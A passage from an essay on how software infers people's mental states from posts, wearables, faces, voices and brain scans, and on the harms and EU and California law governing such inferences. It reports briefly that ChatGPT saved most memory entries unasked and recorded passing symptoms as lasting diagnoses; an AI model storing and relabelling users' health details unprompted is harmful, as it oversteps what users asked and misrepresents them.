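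Studies of social media have another problem, which led Fisher and colleagues to exclude them. Researchers often decide who counts as depressed by having people read the posts, then test whether a model classifies the same posts the same way. This may help explain why accuracy on depression ranges from 50% to 97% across 31 studies in *Large Language Models for Cardiovascular Disease, Cancer, and Mental Disorders*, a review of earlier reviews. For GPT-4, *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* gives a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 77% across conditions including depression and anxiety. The confidence interval for the sensitivity runs from 38% to 97%, so the average is a poor guide to how the model would do in any particular setting.

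Companies can store such conclusions without first making sure they are accurate. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) audited 179,057 real ChatGPT conversations, along with entries in ChatGPT's memory, which carries facts about a user from one chat to the next. ChatGPT saved more than 95% of the entries without being asked. Some recorded a passing symptom as a lasting diagnostic trait. If a user mentioned one month of bad sleep, for example, ChatGPT might treat her as having insomnia in a later chat.

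### Wearable sensors

The wristband measures pulse and skin conductance, which respond to both exertion and emotion. *Differentiating Physical and Psychological Stress Using Wearable Physiological Signals and Salivary Cortisol* (2026) describes a laboratory test of whether software can tell the two apart. Volunteers did hard cycling and took the Trier Social Stress Test, which typically involves giving a speech and doing mental arithmetic in front of a panel. Using wearable data alone, the software recognised 83% of physical stress periods but only 50% of psychological stress periods, classifying the other half of the psychological stress periods as rest.

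Adding measurements of cortisol, a stress hormone, from the volunteers' saliva raised overall accuracy from 78% to 94%, but an employer could not collect saliva without its staff noticing. A pulse also rises for far more reasons during a working day than in a laboratory session, so a wristband that labelled someone "stressed" in a meeting would probably be less accurate than the study's software.

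Depression develops over weeks, which gives the software more data to use. *Using wearable data to detect depression severity across clinical and non-clinical samples* (Hehlmann, Tutunji and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the wristband scheme. It used two weeks of heart rate, sleep and step data from Garmin watches that 282 people wore in daily life. Some were outpatients at a German clinic diagnosed with depression, and the rest were students in the Netherlands. The researchers counted as depressed the 46% of participants who scored 10 or more on the nine-item Patient Health Questionnaire.

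In a test on 85 people whose data it had not seen, the model flagged 27 of the 37 who were depressed (73%) and left 40 of the other 48 unflagged (83%). The paper's summary swaps these two percentages, but the counts of people fit the order given here. The AUC was 0.82.

In the same study, a model that used only whether each person came from the clinic or the university, and no watch data, was also right 79% of the time. The watch model ranked people somewhat better, with an AUC above the other model's 0.78. But the clinic's patients also differed from the students in age and country, and when the researchers controlled for age, the watch model's AUC fell to 0.71. The student project had also turned away people with more severe symptoms, so the watch model mostly had to separate patients in treatment from fairly healthy students. Ruth's employer would want it to distinguish among office workers,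 many of them with mild symptoms, and Hehlmann and colleagues expect it to be less precise for such people.

*The Performance of Wearable Device–Based Artificial Intelligence in Detecting Depression* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined the available studies and found 89% sensitivity and 93% specificity. But 11 of the 16 studies relied on a single public dataset, and most of those 11 describe the same 55 people. One study drew 4,125 samples from them by counting many recordings per person. When a study puts some of a person's recordings in the training data and others in the test data, a model can succeed by recognising the person, which would not help it detect depression in a new employee. Liu and colleagues note that researchers have rarely tested these models on people from outside the original datasets.

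In the few studies that tried to predict depressive episodes, instead of detecting existing depression, specificity was only 65%. If an employer used such a model to forecast which employees would become depressed, it would wrongly flag about a third of those who stayed well.

Training on more data may make these inferences more accurate. *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that Google researchers trained on more than a trillion minutes of sensor readings from five million people. They adapted it to 35 health predictions, eight of them about mental health, and tested these on 13,985 other people. The model beat conventional methods on 34 of the 35, and it needed fewer people with known diagnoses to learn a new task. A vendor with access to such a model could train it to predict depression using questionnaire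 answers from far fewer volunteers.

Narayanswamy and colleagues also compared the model with predictions from demographic facts alone. On 6 of 30 tasks, the sensor data did no better. Any claim that a wristband reveals someone's mood needs the same check, because an employer already knows Ruth's age and sex and may be able to infer from them part of what the wristband seems to reveal.

### Faces and voices

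Scientists disagree about whether faces reliably show what people feel. From the late 1960s the psychologist Paul Ekman argued that a few basic emotions, such as anger, fear and happiness, each have a facial expression that people everywhere produce and recognise. Much emotion recognition software assumes this, and classifies a scowl as anger and a smile as happiness.

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the research and rejected the inference from facial expressions to emotions. It examined how often people make the expected face when they feel an emotion and how often they make it when they don't, which roughly correspond to sensitivity and specificity. People scowl in anger more often than chance would predict, but only about 30% of the time. They also scowl for other reasons, such as concentration. A camera that looked for scowls in an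 office would therefore miss most of the anger and flag some people who were concentrating.

The evidence that people everywhere recognise the same emotions in faces has also been criticised. In many experiments, participants matched photographs of actors posing exaggerated expressions to a short list of emotion words. Agreement was high, but it fell when participants described the faces in their own words or came from small societies with little contact with the West.

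On the other side of the dispute, *Sixteen Facial Expressions Occur in Similar Contexts Worldwide* (Cowen, Keltner and colleagues, 2021) reports a software analysis of six million online videos from 144 countries. Particular expressions tended to occur in particular situations, such as weddings or sporting events, and about 70% of these associations held across 12 world regions. This is good evidence that expressions are not arbitrary. But nobody asked the people in the videos what they felt, and the software had learned its categories from human raters' judgments of other faces.

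Facial expressions can follow common patterns across millions of videos and still be weak evidence of what one person feels at one moment. Someone who knows Ruth well also considers the situation, her words and her usual manner, but a camera above her desk captures little of this. Reported accuracy for emotion recognition software often means agreement with raters who looked at the same faces, so it can be high even when the raters are wrong about what people felt.

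Detecting depression from speech raises fewer theoretical disputes, because the software needn't assume that each emotion has its own sound. It looks for statistical differences in pitch, pace and pauses. Mazur, Costantino and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool to Detect Signals Consistent With Moderate to Severe Depression*, tested a commercial tool that needs about 25 seconds of free speech. Measured against scores on the nine-item Patient Health Questionnaire, it had a sensitivity of 71.3% and a specificity of 73.5%, a little worse than the illustrative wristband software. But a company that already records its staff's calls could use a tool like this without asking anyone to wear a device.

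### Brain recordings

Inferring language from brain scans has so far required a great deal of cooperation from the person being scanned. In *Semantic Reconstruction of Continuous Language from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*, Tang, LeBel and colleagues (2023) used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks blood flow in the brain, to scan three participants while each listened to 16 hours of stories. A model trained on each participant's scans could then produce text that captured the gist of a new story the participant heard, or of one they silently imagined telling, though it often got the words wrong.

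The researchers also tested whether the method would work on someone unwilling. A model trained on one participant did barely better than chance on another. Participants could defeat a model trained on their own brains by counting, naming animals or telling themselves a different story while they listened.

The first of these obstacles has since shrunk. *Semantic Language Decoding Across Participants and Stimulus Modalities* (Tang and Huth, 2025) adapted a model trained on other people to a new participant with about an hour of scanning. The new participant could watch short silent films instead of listening to language, but still had to lie motionless in a scanner and pay attention.

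Horikawa (2025), in *Mind Captioning*, used brain activity to generate written descriptions of what people saw, without relying on the brain's language areas. Six participants watched more than 2,000 short video clips during fMRI scans. Using the descriptions generated for new clips, Horikawa could pick the right clip from 100 candidates nearly half the time, compared with 1% by chance. The method also worked when participants recalled a clip from memory, with a success rate of up to about 40% for some of them.

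These results come from laboratory studies of a few volunteers who gave hours of their time. An employer could not reproduce them with a headset, let alone in secret. They concern what Ienca calls mental privacy in the narrow sense, which covers the decoding of present thoughts and perceptions. Brain scans have done much worse at revealing a condition such as depression. *A Systematic Evaluation of Machine Learning-Based Biomarkers for Major Depressive Disorder* (Winter, Blanke and colleagues, 2024) tested many kinds of model on scans and other data from 1,801 people, about half of whom had major depression. Accuracy ranged from 48% to 62%, where chance is about 50%.

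An employer may learn less about a worker's depression from a brain scan than from two weeks of sleep and heart rate records, even if the scan can be used to roughly describe the film the worker is watching. The studies involved different people, though, so they are hard to compare. A film changes from moment to moment, so a researcher can collect thousands of examples of brain activity matched to film content from one cooperative person. Depression takes many forms, and because it varies between people, each participant contributes only one example.

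### Published error rates applied to the wristband scheme

The published rates allow a rough comparison between methods if each is applied to the same imaginary workforce, with 100 depressed employees among 1,000.

| Source of the rates | Setting | Flagged correctly | Flagged wrongly | Share of flagged staff who are depressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watches, Hehlmann and colleagues | Daily life; patients and students | 73 | 150 | 33% |
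| Wearables, Liu and colleagues | Pooled studies, mostly one dataset | 89 | 63 | 59% |
| Voice, Mazur and colleagues | Short recordings of free speech | 71 | 239 | 23% |
| ChatGPT histories, Sehgal and colleagues | Real use | 49 | 289 | 14% |

Most people on the employer's list would be depressed only at the accuracy reported in the pooled wearable studies, which mostly reuse one small dataset. The share of flagged people who are depressed depends as much on how common depression is as on the method. Liu and colleagues calculate that if 20% of people were depressed, 76% of those flagged would be. The figure falls to 59% in this workforce only because 10% of its people are depressed.

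The table also overstates the methods' accuracy by assuming that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when a vendor moves from the researchers' volunteers to an ordinary workplace. Both tend to fall in that move if the study's participants were either clearly ill or clearly well. All four sources also rely, at least in part, on questionnaires or rating scales, so a clinician may diagnose some of the people counted as mistakes and not diagnose some of those counted as successes.

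If a vendor raises the score at which its software flags someone, the list would be shorter and a larger share of the people on it would be depressed, but the software would miss more of those who need help. An employer that offers everyone on the list a confidential appointment can tolerate many false flags. But if it uses the list to decide promotions, the rates from Hehlmann and colleagues imply that it would pass over two employees who are not depressed for every one who is.

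## Whether the harm lies in the inference or in its use

An employer that passes over two employees who are not depressed for every one who is harms all three. But it harms them by its promotion decisions, and it is less clear whether the software had already harmed them by putting their names on a list. Three questions help to separate a conclusion from what someone does with it:

- Would the same harm have followed if the organisation had learned the fact because somebody disclosed it?
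- Would there have been any harm if the organisation had drawn the conclusion and never used it?
- Would there have been harm if the conclusion had been false?

If a leaked record would have hurt Ruth just as much as the estimate, the harm comes from what her employer knows, and inference is only one way of finding it out. If the estimate would not have hurt her unless her employer used it, the harm comes from its use. And if a false estimate would have hurt her as much as a true one, the harm can't be that her employer learned something private about her.

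Solove's list of privacy problems separates some of these possibilities. *User Privacy Harms and Risks in Conversational AI* (Gumusel, Zhou and Sanfilippo, 2024) summarizes "secondary use" as using data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for, and "distortion" as exposing a person to the public inaccurately. Both are separate entries from disclosure.

### Target's pregnancy score

Andrew Pole became a statistician at the US retailer Target in 2002. Two colleagues from marketing soon asked him whether he could work out that a customer was pregnant, "even if she didn't want us to know" (Duhigg, *How Companies Learn Your Secrets*, New York Times, 2012). Birth records are usually public, so new parents receive advertisements from many companies at once. Target wanted to reach women in their second trimester, before its competitors knew.

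Pole started with Target's baby-shower registry, whose members had told the company their due dates, and studied how their shopping changed as those dates approached. They bought more unscented lotion around the start of the second trimester, and supplements such as calcium and zinc during the first 20 weeks. Pole used purchases of about 25 products to give each shopper a pregnancy score and estimate her due date. He then scored every regular female shopper in Target's national database, which produced a list of tens of thousands of women who were probably pregnant. The registry members played the same part as the volunteers in the wristband scheme.

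Pole himself described the project in a 2010 conference talk, so its existence is well documented. Machine Learning Times' *Did Target Really Predict a Teen's Pregnancy?* reprints an account by the conference's organiser, Eric Siegel, who says that nobody in the audience reacted to the talk. Target told Duhigg that almost all of his statements contained inaccurate information, but would not say which. Duhigg's article gives no error rate for the score. Its one figure, an 87% chance of pregnancy, is for an imaginary shopper whom a Target employee used as an example.

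The evidence for the best-known part of the story is much weaker. A man reportedly complained at a store near Minneapolis that his daughter, a high school student, had received coupons for baby clothes and cribs. A few days later he apologised to the manager after learning that she was pregnant. Duhigg heard this from an unnamed employee who took part in the conversation. Siegel objects that the article implies, without showing, that Pole's model had identified the girl. AI Incident Database's *Target didn't figure out a teen girl was pregnant before her father* (2020), a copy of a blog post, adds that coupons mailed at random would also reach some pregnant teenagers, and that one correct guess doesn't show how accurate a model is.

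Machine Learning Times also argues that Target hid its baby advertisements among others, so the father should not have noticed anything. This objection is weaker because Duhigg, who describes the practice as a response to women's reactions in tests, doesn't say whether it began before or after the girl's coupons arrived.

Legal writers have nonetheless repeated the story as fact. *What We Don't Know They Know* (Holder, 2020) opens with it and states that Target discovered the girl's pregnancy by analysing her purchases. Justia Verdict's *Should Target Tell Your Loved Ones You Are Pregnant, Or Should You?* (2012) also accepts it, and its title places the harm in relatives being told. If the story is true, that is the right place to locate the harm, because the girl's father would have found the same coupons if she had joined the registry herself and Target had mailed them to her home. In both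 cases, the mailing would have exposed her by disclosing her pregnancy to the wrong person.

The documented part of the case is more useful for thinking about inference. When Target mailed advertisements to a small random sample of the women on Pole's list, some reacted badly. The company then put a lawn mower next to the diapers and coupons for wineglasses next to the infant clothes, so the baby products seemed to be there by chance. An executive told Duhigg that a woman would use the coupons as long as she "thinks she hasn't been spied on".

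Few of the women would be likely to see the disguise as a remedy, though it would have been one if the only harm were the discomfort of finding out. One explanation is that the disguise was a further wrong, a deception, but did no further harm. Another is that the women had already lost the choice of when to tell people, whether or not they noticed. Calo's account fits the first explanation better, and Cofone's fits the second. The two accounts would differ in the same way if Pole had deleted the list without mailing anyone.

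Mistakes in the score were probably trivial for most women, who could throw the coupons away, but not for a woman who had just miscarried. Her score might have been right when the program calculated it, but Target could keep sending her coupons timed to the stages of her pregnancy.

### People who never joined a network

Target's shoppers had bought from the company, but Garcia (2017), in *Leaking privacy and shadow profiles in online social networks*, tested whether a social network could infer facts about people who had never joined it. Scientific American reports that he used data from Friendster, which has since closed, to predict the sexual orientation and relationship status of members' contacts who had no account. He measured how well the predictions worked at different stages of the network's past growth. They improved as the network grew and as more members shared their contact lists,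 and each effect strengthened the other.

Even links between people who are not on a social network can be predicted. In *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)*, Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues (2012) predicted whether two non-members who knew the same member also knew each other, using members' connections with one another and their email contacts with non-members.

Neither study shows that any company keeps such profiles. Science News' *On social media, privacy is no longer a personal choice* reports Garcia's caution that his result means only that networks could build them. He deliberately used only the most basic public information.

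Suppose a network predicted that a man who had never joined was gay. The same hostile employer or government could have obtained the same fact if one of his friends had told the network. But the friend could have chosen not to tell, and Garcia's method works even if nobody says anything about the man's sexuality.

The prediction could endanger the man even if the network never used it, because a thief might steal it or the police might demand it. Calo would call this a risk of harm. In a student essay, *AI, Privacy, and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference*, Ogbogu (2026) places the problem earlier, in a system's ability to make such inferences, even if it never stores one, and would have regulators audit what a model can infer. Audits would give regulators something to inspect before anyone suffers, but treating the ability itself as a harm is too broad. It would mean that a network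 with enough members harms outsiders merely by holding its members' data, as if the neighbour with the X-ray device harmed the couple next door by owning it.

A false prediction that a man is gay might be just as dangerous as a true one, because the bigot in Munch's argument needs no proof and would act on either.

### Credit and insurance scores

Holder distinguishes between profiling, which means inferring something about a person from others who seem statistically similar, and scoring, which means ranking people by such inferences. Organisations use both to judge creditworthiness, insurance risk and suitability for jobs.

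The harm from a credit score is hard to compare with the harm from a disclosure, because nobody could have disclosed that a borrower will default next year. The nearest equivalent is disclosing the evidence, such as missed payments. A lender who heard about missed payments from the borrower's brother would probably refuse the loan too, and the borrower would lose the same amount of money.

How much harm an unused score does depends on what it reveals. A credit score that no lender consults seems to do very little. Holder cites a report on a score from the US Department of Health and Human Services that in effect measured how sick a person was. Many people would object to a stranger having that number, even if the stranger never used it, just as they would object to a stranger having their medical file.

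Error matters more here than in the pregnancy case. The incidents that Gajavalli and colleagues collected from a public database include MiDAS, a Michigan system that wrongly accused people of unemployment fraud. The people accused complained that the accusations were false. A borrower with an accurate score has less to complain about, although she may still object that the lender relied on unfair evidence. By contrast, greater accuracy in a pregnancy score reduces the number of women who receive pointless coupons but increases the number whose secret the company knows.

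Holder argues that inferences expose people to the same kinds of harm as other personal data, such as harm to their dignity and reputation, and also make immediate threats to their safety or livelihood more likely. On this view, inference differs from disclosure mostly in how much harm it does.

### Stress monitoring at work

Suppose the wristband software now shows "stressed" on the manager's screen, without giving a reason, whenever Ruth's readings pass a certain level. He takes her off an important project as a result. She might also have lost the project by telling him how she felt, but then she could have picked the moment and explained that the stress would end with Friday's deadline.

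Ruth would also lose this choice if a colleague told the manager. But the colleague would have to notice that something was wrong, and could hardly report on her every ten minutes. Inference differs here because the observation is continuous, so a single estimate that Ruth was stressed last Tuesday would be much closer to the colleague's remark.

Even if nobody ever opens the screen, staff who know it exists may spend the day trying to look calm, or avoid an argument they ought to have. This burdens them although no one has used the data. If the staff don't know about the screen, the case is like Pole's list before any mailing, and the same disagreement about harm applies. So it matters whether the person knew that someone might be making an inference, as well as whether anyone used it.

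False readings would harm people in several ways. Someone who has just run up the stairs may register as stressed and lose the project. She may also have to dispute a device's reading of her own feelings, which Chandler thought could lead people to doubt themselves. Staying calm takes at least as much effort when the device is inaccurate, and perhaps more, because she can't learn what sets it off.

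### Where mental states differ from the older cases

| Case | Same harm if someone had disclosed it? | Harm if nobody used it? | Harm if false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy score | Largely, since the coupons expose the woman either way | Disputed | Usually small |
| Prediction about a non-member | Yes, but a friend could have kept quiet | At least a risk | Yes, possibly as much |
| Credit score | No existing fact to disclose | Little, unless the score reveals something sensitive | Yes, usually more |
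| Stress display at work | Only partly | Yes, if staff know about it | Yes |

An estimate of depression most resembles the pregnancy score. Both concern the body, both reveal something people like to announce in their own time, and both models were trained on data from people who had already told somebody. The estimates may therefore be less accurate for people who are keeping the condition secret. A woman who is hiding a pregnancy may shop differently from one who has joined a gift registry, and an employee who hides depression may behave differently from a volunteer who reports it on a questionnaire.

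But a pregnancy soon becomes visible, so Target could deprive a woman of only a few months in which to choose whom to tell, whereas depression may go unnoticed for years. A woman also usually confirms her pregnancy with a test before the shop knows anything, while Ruth might first hear of her possible depression from her employer. Target could follow shoppers through credit cards and coupons, so a cautious customer could pay cash, but Ruth can only take the wristband off, if her employer lets her.

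Like the credit score, the depression estimate also gives a degree of risk, and the company decides how high that risk must be before it acts. But a lender who makes a loan eventually learns whether the borrower repaid it. Ruth's employer may never learn whether she was depressed, so it may never discover that the software was wrong.

A stress display, unlike a pregnancy score, can also be self-fulfilling, like the predictions that Matsumi and Solove describe. An employee who knows that her manager is watching for signs of stress may well become more stressed, and her employer could take the added stress as a fact about her.

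### What people object to

Gajavalli and colleagues propose treating privacy as protection against harms from the use of personal data, however an organisation obtained it. To measure privacy in this sense, they surveyed 400 college and university students in 2025. Each student read about software that either predicts who will drop out of a course or recommends job candidates. The instructions said that such software can infer personal attributes from sources like online profiles and use those attributes to make decisions.

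The students considered six kinds of data: demographics, personality, emotional state, motivation, creativity and impairment. For each kind, they rated 14 statements about possible harms from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). One statement was that using personality traits to decide dropout risk can lead to biased decisions. Others concerned stress, manipulation, harassment and wrong inferences.

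On average, the students agreed that using demographics, emotional states or impairments could lead to nearly all of the harms, both in hiring and in predicting dropouts. They saw using motivation and problem-solving ability as harmful in predicting dropouts but not in hiring. They also tended to regard emotional states and impairments as private in themselves, but were much less inclined to say this about demographics or personality, even when they expected using them to cause harm.

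This result, the study's most relevant to mental states, suggests that people mind software using their age against them but don't mind others knowing it, whereas they mind both when it comes to their emotions. Among the students, women agreed more strongly than men that using emotional states to predict dropout invades privacy, with average ratings of 1.00 and 0.28. In the hiring survey, men and women did not differ significantly, but people over 24 expected more harm from the use of emotional states than younger people did.

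The survey can't separate inference from use, because every statement described software that did both. No version had the student tell the college about her feelings, or had the software infer them and do nothing with them. Gajavalli and colleagues note that surveillance can cause harm even if nobody uses the data, and they leave this for future research. The survey was also about applicants, who might feel differently from staff whose employer monitors them every day.

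Answers to the 14 statements were so closely correlated that Gajavalli and colleagues treat them as a single measure of privacy harm. But the correlation could also appear if some students disliked automated decisions and agreed with every complaint about them.

Martin and Nissenbaum (2020), in *What Is It About Location?*, come closer to isolating the effect of a conclusion. About 1,500 people from a panel representative of the US population each took one of three surveys. They rated 30 short descriptions of someone collecting location data, on a scale from −100 ("Definitely Not OK") to 100 ("Definitely OK"). In the simplest version, for example, an employer acquired location data from a mapping app and used it to figure out whether a person was at a liquor store. Another version added how long the tracking lasted, and the fullest also added an inference, such as whether the person had a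 drinking problem.

| Version of the survey | Average rating | Average when the FBI collects the data | Average when a commercial service collects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place only | −29 | 0 | −47 |
| Place and duration | −36 | −11 | −46 |
| Place, duration and inference | −46 | −36 | −47 |

Adding the inference lowered the average rating, and with the inference included, the length of the tracking hardly mattered. Martin and Nissenbaum conclude that people who worry about long surveillance are really worried about what it reveals. The ratings fell even though the descriptions never mentioned a consequence such as losing a job or paying a higher price. This is some evidence that people object to certain inferences apart from how they are used. However, respondents could easily imagine what an employer might do about a drinking problem. Different people also answered each version, so part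 of the gap may reflect differences between the groups.

The commercial service's ratings barely moved. People may already assume that companies draw such inferences, or they may distrust companies so much that the details make no difference. Employers were rated about as poorly as commercial services. *Measuring Privacy* (Martin and Nissenbaum, 2016), an earlier survey of 569 people, also found that judgements about sensitive information depended heavily on who received it and how they used it.

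In the fullest version of the location survey, people were more critical of inferences about voting and attending protests than of inferences about health. They rated inferring a chronic illness from a visit to a clinic about the same as inferring who someone's friends were from a visit to a restaurant. This suggests that the public doesn't always find inferences about the body the most intrusive, although readings taken from the body itself might provoke a different response.

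### What a better experiment could show

The location survey compared a smaller inference with a larger one rather than inference with disclosure, because even in its simplest description someone used the data to work out where a person had been. An experiment comparing inference with disclosure would have to keep the fact the same. Respondents could read that Ruth is depressed and that her manager finds out in one of four ways: she tells him, a colleague tells him, he reads a leaked medical record, or he reads the software's estimate. In half of the descriptions he would do nothing, and in the other half he would take her off a project. Other versions would make the information false. The manager's evidence would also have to be equally strong in every description, or respondents might just be reacting to the software's unreliability.

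If people rated the software's estimate about the same as the leaked record, the result would fit Munch's comparison of predicting a secret to X-raying a safe. If they rated it more like Ruth telling her manager herself, the result would fit Mainz's view better. If the ratings depended almost entirely on whether she lost the project, most of the public's objection would be to how the information was used.

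Such ratings would be fairly direct evidence of subjective harm, because someone who strongly dislikes the idea of her employer estimating her mood will probably be upset to discover that it does. The ratings would be much weaker evidence of objective harm, because people can misjudge how often a harm occurs.

Ratings can't establish that an inference is wrong. Martin and Nissenbaum asked whether each practice was "OK" to capture both what people expect and what they think acceptable, and they explicitly set aside whether the norms behind the answers are morally legitimate. People may accept an unfair practice because they are used to it. They also judge a practice differently when it affects them. In a pilot study, descriptions of tracking "you" received an average rating of about −35, compared with −27 for "a person". It isn't obvious which figure a moral argument should use, because a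 person who is tracked may exaggerate how serious it is, and a bystander may not have thought about what it would be like.

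## How the law treats inferred information

Crawford and Schultz complained that US law lets a company predict a fact it would need permission to ask about, and this is still broadly true of federal law. But the European Union and California now treat a conclusion about a person as information about that person, and both restrict the conclusions an employer may draw. The remaining gaps depend mostly on which sensor the data came from, who holds the estimate and what decision it is used for.

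### Conclusions as personal data in the EU

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". This includes information the person did not supply, but the Court of Justice of the European Union took some time to settle how the definition applies to conclusions about people. In *YS and Others* (2014), applicants for Dutch residence permits asked to see officials' internal notes analysing their applications. The Court held that the facts about the applicants in the notes were personal data but the legal analysis was not. In *Nowak* (2017), a trainee accountant in Ireland asked for his failed exam script. The Court held that his answers and the examiner's comments were both his personal data, because "any information" includes opinions and assessments that relate to someone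 by their content, purpose or effect.

The estimate of Ruth's mood meets all three tests. It describes her, the vendor calculated it to assess her, and it may affect her job. It would still relate to her if it were false. She can therefore ask for a copy.

Correcting an inference is harder. The GDPR gives people a right to correct inaccurate data, but the vendor could reply that its records accurately show what the software calculated. A psychiatrist's report might prove that Ruth isn't depressed without proving that the software's probability of six in ten was wrong. Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed their right to reasonable inferences partly to fill this gap.

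### Data that reveal sensitive facts indirectly

The GDPR prohibits processing certain sensitive data, including data about health, sexual orientation and political opinions, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. Its preamble describes health data as information about someone's "past, current or future physical or mental health status", so a forecast that a person will become depressed next year could also count as health data.

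The leading case on indirect evidence is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20, 2022). A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and the authorities published declarations online. A declaration could name the person's spouse or partner, and readers could deduce the person's sexual orientation from that name. The Court held that publishing such names counted as processing sensitive data, although the declaration never mentioned sexual orientation. *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*, a summary by the Irish law firm Matheson, explains that the ruling covers any personal data "liable indirectly to reveal sensitive information".

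Two later rulings deal with conclusions that are false or only probable. In a 2023 case about Meta's tracking of people across websites, the Court held that the prohibition applies even if the information revealed is incorrect or the company was not trying to obtain it. In a 2024 case about a German pharmacy that sold medicines through Amazon, it held that a customer's order is health data even though the medicine might be for someone else. Philosophers still disagree about whether a false belief can reduce someone's privacy, but the GDPR protects Ruth in either case.

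If the rulings make data sensitive whenever someone could deduce a sensitive fact from them, Ruth's pulse readings may be health data before the vendor runs any depression software, and so may much other data. Engelmann and Nissenbaum worry that every category of data could collapse into every other in this way. Companies can't avoid the problem by deleting the sensitive columns from a database. Van Bael & Bellis' *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data*, another law firm's analysis, advises them to also check whether their software uses proxies for sensitive data.

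European regulators reached a strict conclusion about wristbands at work before any of these rulings. In a 2017 opinion, they considered an employer that gives its staff fitness trackers that record heartbeat and sleep. They thought employees could hardly ever refuse freely, so the employer couldn't rely on their consent to process the health data. Having an outside company report only group averages would not make the scheme lawful. The opinion isn't binding, but Ruth's employer would have to explain why its scheme was different.

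### Scores as automated decisions

The GDPR also gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A vendor might say that the right doesn't apply to it, because it only supplies a number and the manager decides.

Case C-634/21 began after a lender refused someone a loan on receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score, but it described its method only in outline because it considered the details a trade secret. SCHUFA also argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the lender would owe the applicant an explanation it didn't have,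 and SCHUFA, which had the explanation, would owe nothing.

The ruling therefore attaches legal duties to the step in the wristband scheme where the vendor draws conclusions about people. If Ruth's manager largely follows the estimates when he draws up the promotion list, the vendor is probably making a decision about Ruth when it calculates her estimate. The scheme would then need a legal basis for automated decisions, and Ruth could ask for a human review, give her side and contest the result. If the manager considers the estimate but gives it little weight, these protections may not apply.

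In February 2025 the Court clarified what explanation people are owed when a system uses their data to make an automated decision. The case was brought by an Austrian who had been refused a phone contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of how the system had used their data, and that a formula was not enough. If the credit agency claimed that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which would decide how much the customer could see. Crawford and Schultz had suggested a similar role for a neutral arbiter.

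### The EU's ban on inferring emotions at work

The EU's AI Act regulates the inference itself. Since 2 February 2025 it has prohibited the sale and use of AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The preamble justifies the ban on two grounds: such systems are unreliable, partly because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and employers and schools have much more power than the people they would monitor.

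The Act defines emotion recognition in terms of biometric data, such as faces, voices and other bodily measurements. The ban therefore would not cover software that looked for low mood in Ruth's emails, though the GDPR would still apply. The preamble also excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, so an airline may use software to detect tired pilots.

Depression is hard to place in either group because it is both a medical condition and a state of feeling. In guidelines published in February 2025, the European Commission interprets the medical exception as covering medical devices used for diagnosis or treatment, but not general wellbeing. It gives software intended to detect burnout or depression at work as an example of a system that would remain prohibited. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but under this interpretation the vendor couldn't lawfully sell its depression software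 to an employer in the EU, regardless of how accurate it was or what Ruth had signed.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes its purpose as cutting businesses' compliance costs. The Commission wanted to specify that information isn't personal data for an organisation that has no reasonable means of identifying the person. If Ruth's employer kept the list of names and the vendor saw only staff numbers, the vendor might argue that her readings and estimate were not personal data in its hands.

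A draft leaked before the proposal would also have limited some kinds of sensitive data to information that directly reveals a sensitive fact, undoing much of the Lithuanian ruling. The Commission dropped that change from its final proposal, which kept the categories of sensitive data and added exceptions, including one for sensitive data that remain in the material used to develop and run AI systems.

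The member states announced their own negotiating position on 21 October in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They want to keep the existing definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. They would also clarify the law on pseudonymisation, the practice of replacing names with codes, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). The Council still has to negotiate with the European Parliament, and the present definitions apply until the two agree on a text.

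### California's right to see inferences

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) lists inferences that a business draws "to create a profile about a consumer" as an example of personal information, such as inferences about the person's psychological trends, predispositions and behaviour. The California Attorney General's *Opinion No. 20-303* (2022) concludes that people can generally demand to see the inferences that a business generates internally.

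The opinion sets two conditions. The business must have drawn the inference from one of the kinds of information the Act lists, which include purchases, biometric information and browsing. It must also have used the inference to create a profile. A shop that infers a customer's full postal code to deliver a parcel and then deletes the code has not created a profile.

A business covered by the Act has to reveal its conclusions on request, wherever the underlying information came from. If it drew a conclusion from public records, it has to reveal the conclusion but not the records. It therefore couldn't withhold conclusions drawn from tweets by arguing, as Samaritans did in defence of Radar, that the tweets were public.

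The Attorney General also rejected the argument that a business doesn't "collect" an inference it makes itself. The Act gives a person access to information collected *about* them, which is broader than information collected *from* them. Trade secrets have some protection, so the business doesn't have to disclose its algorithm. It must still disclose the result the algorithm produced for that person, and it can't refuse simply by labelling the result proprietary.

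Until the end of 2026, the right to delete is narrower than the right to see, because it covers only information that a business has collected from the person. A business can keep whatever it obtained from third parties, according to CalPrivacy's *California Legislature Advances Bill to Strengthen Deletion Rights* (2026). From 1 January 2027, SB 923, which became law in September 2026, extends the right to information collected "from or about" the consumer (CalMatters, 2026). The legislature's findings mention data from third parties and not inferences, but on the Attorney General's reading of "about", Ruth could then ask for the deletion of her estimate too. A business can still refuse for several reasons, including that it needs the data solely for internal uses that match the person's expectations and the context in which they provided the information, a test similar to Nissenbaum's.

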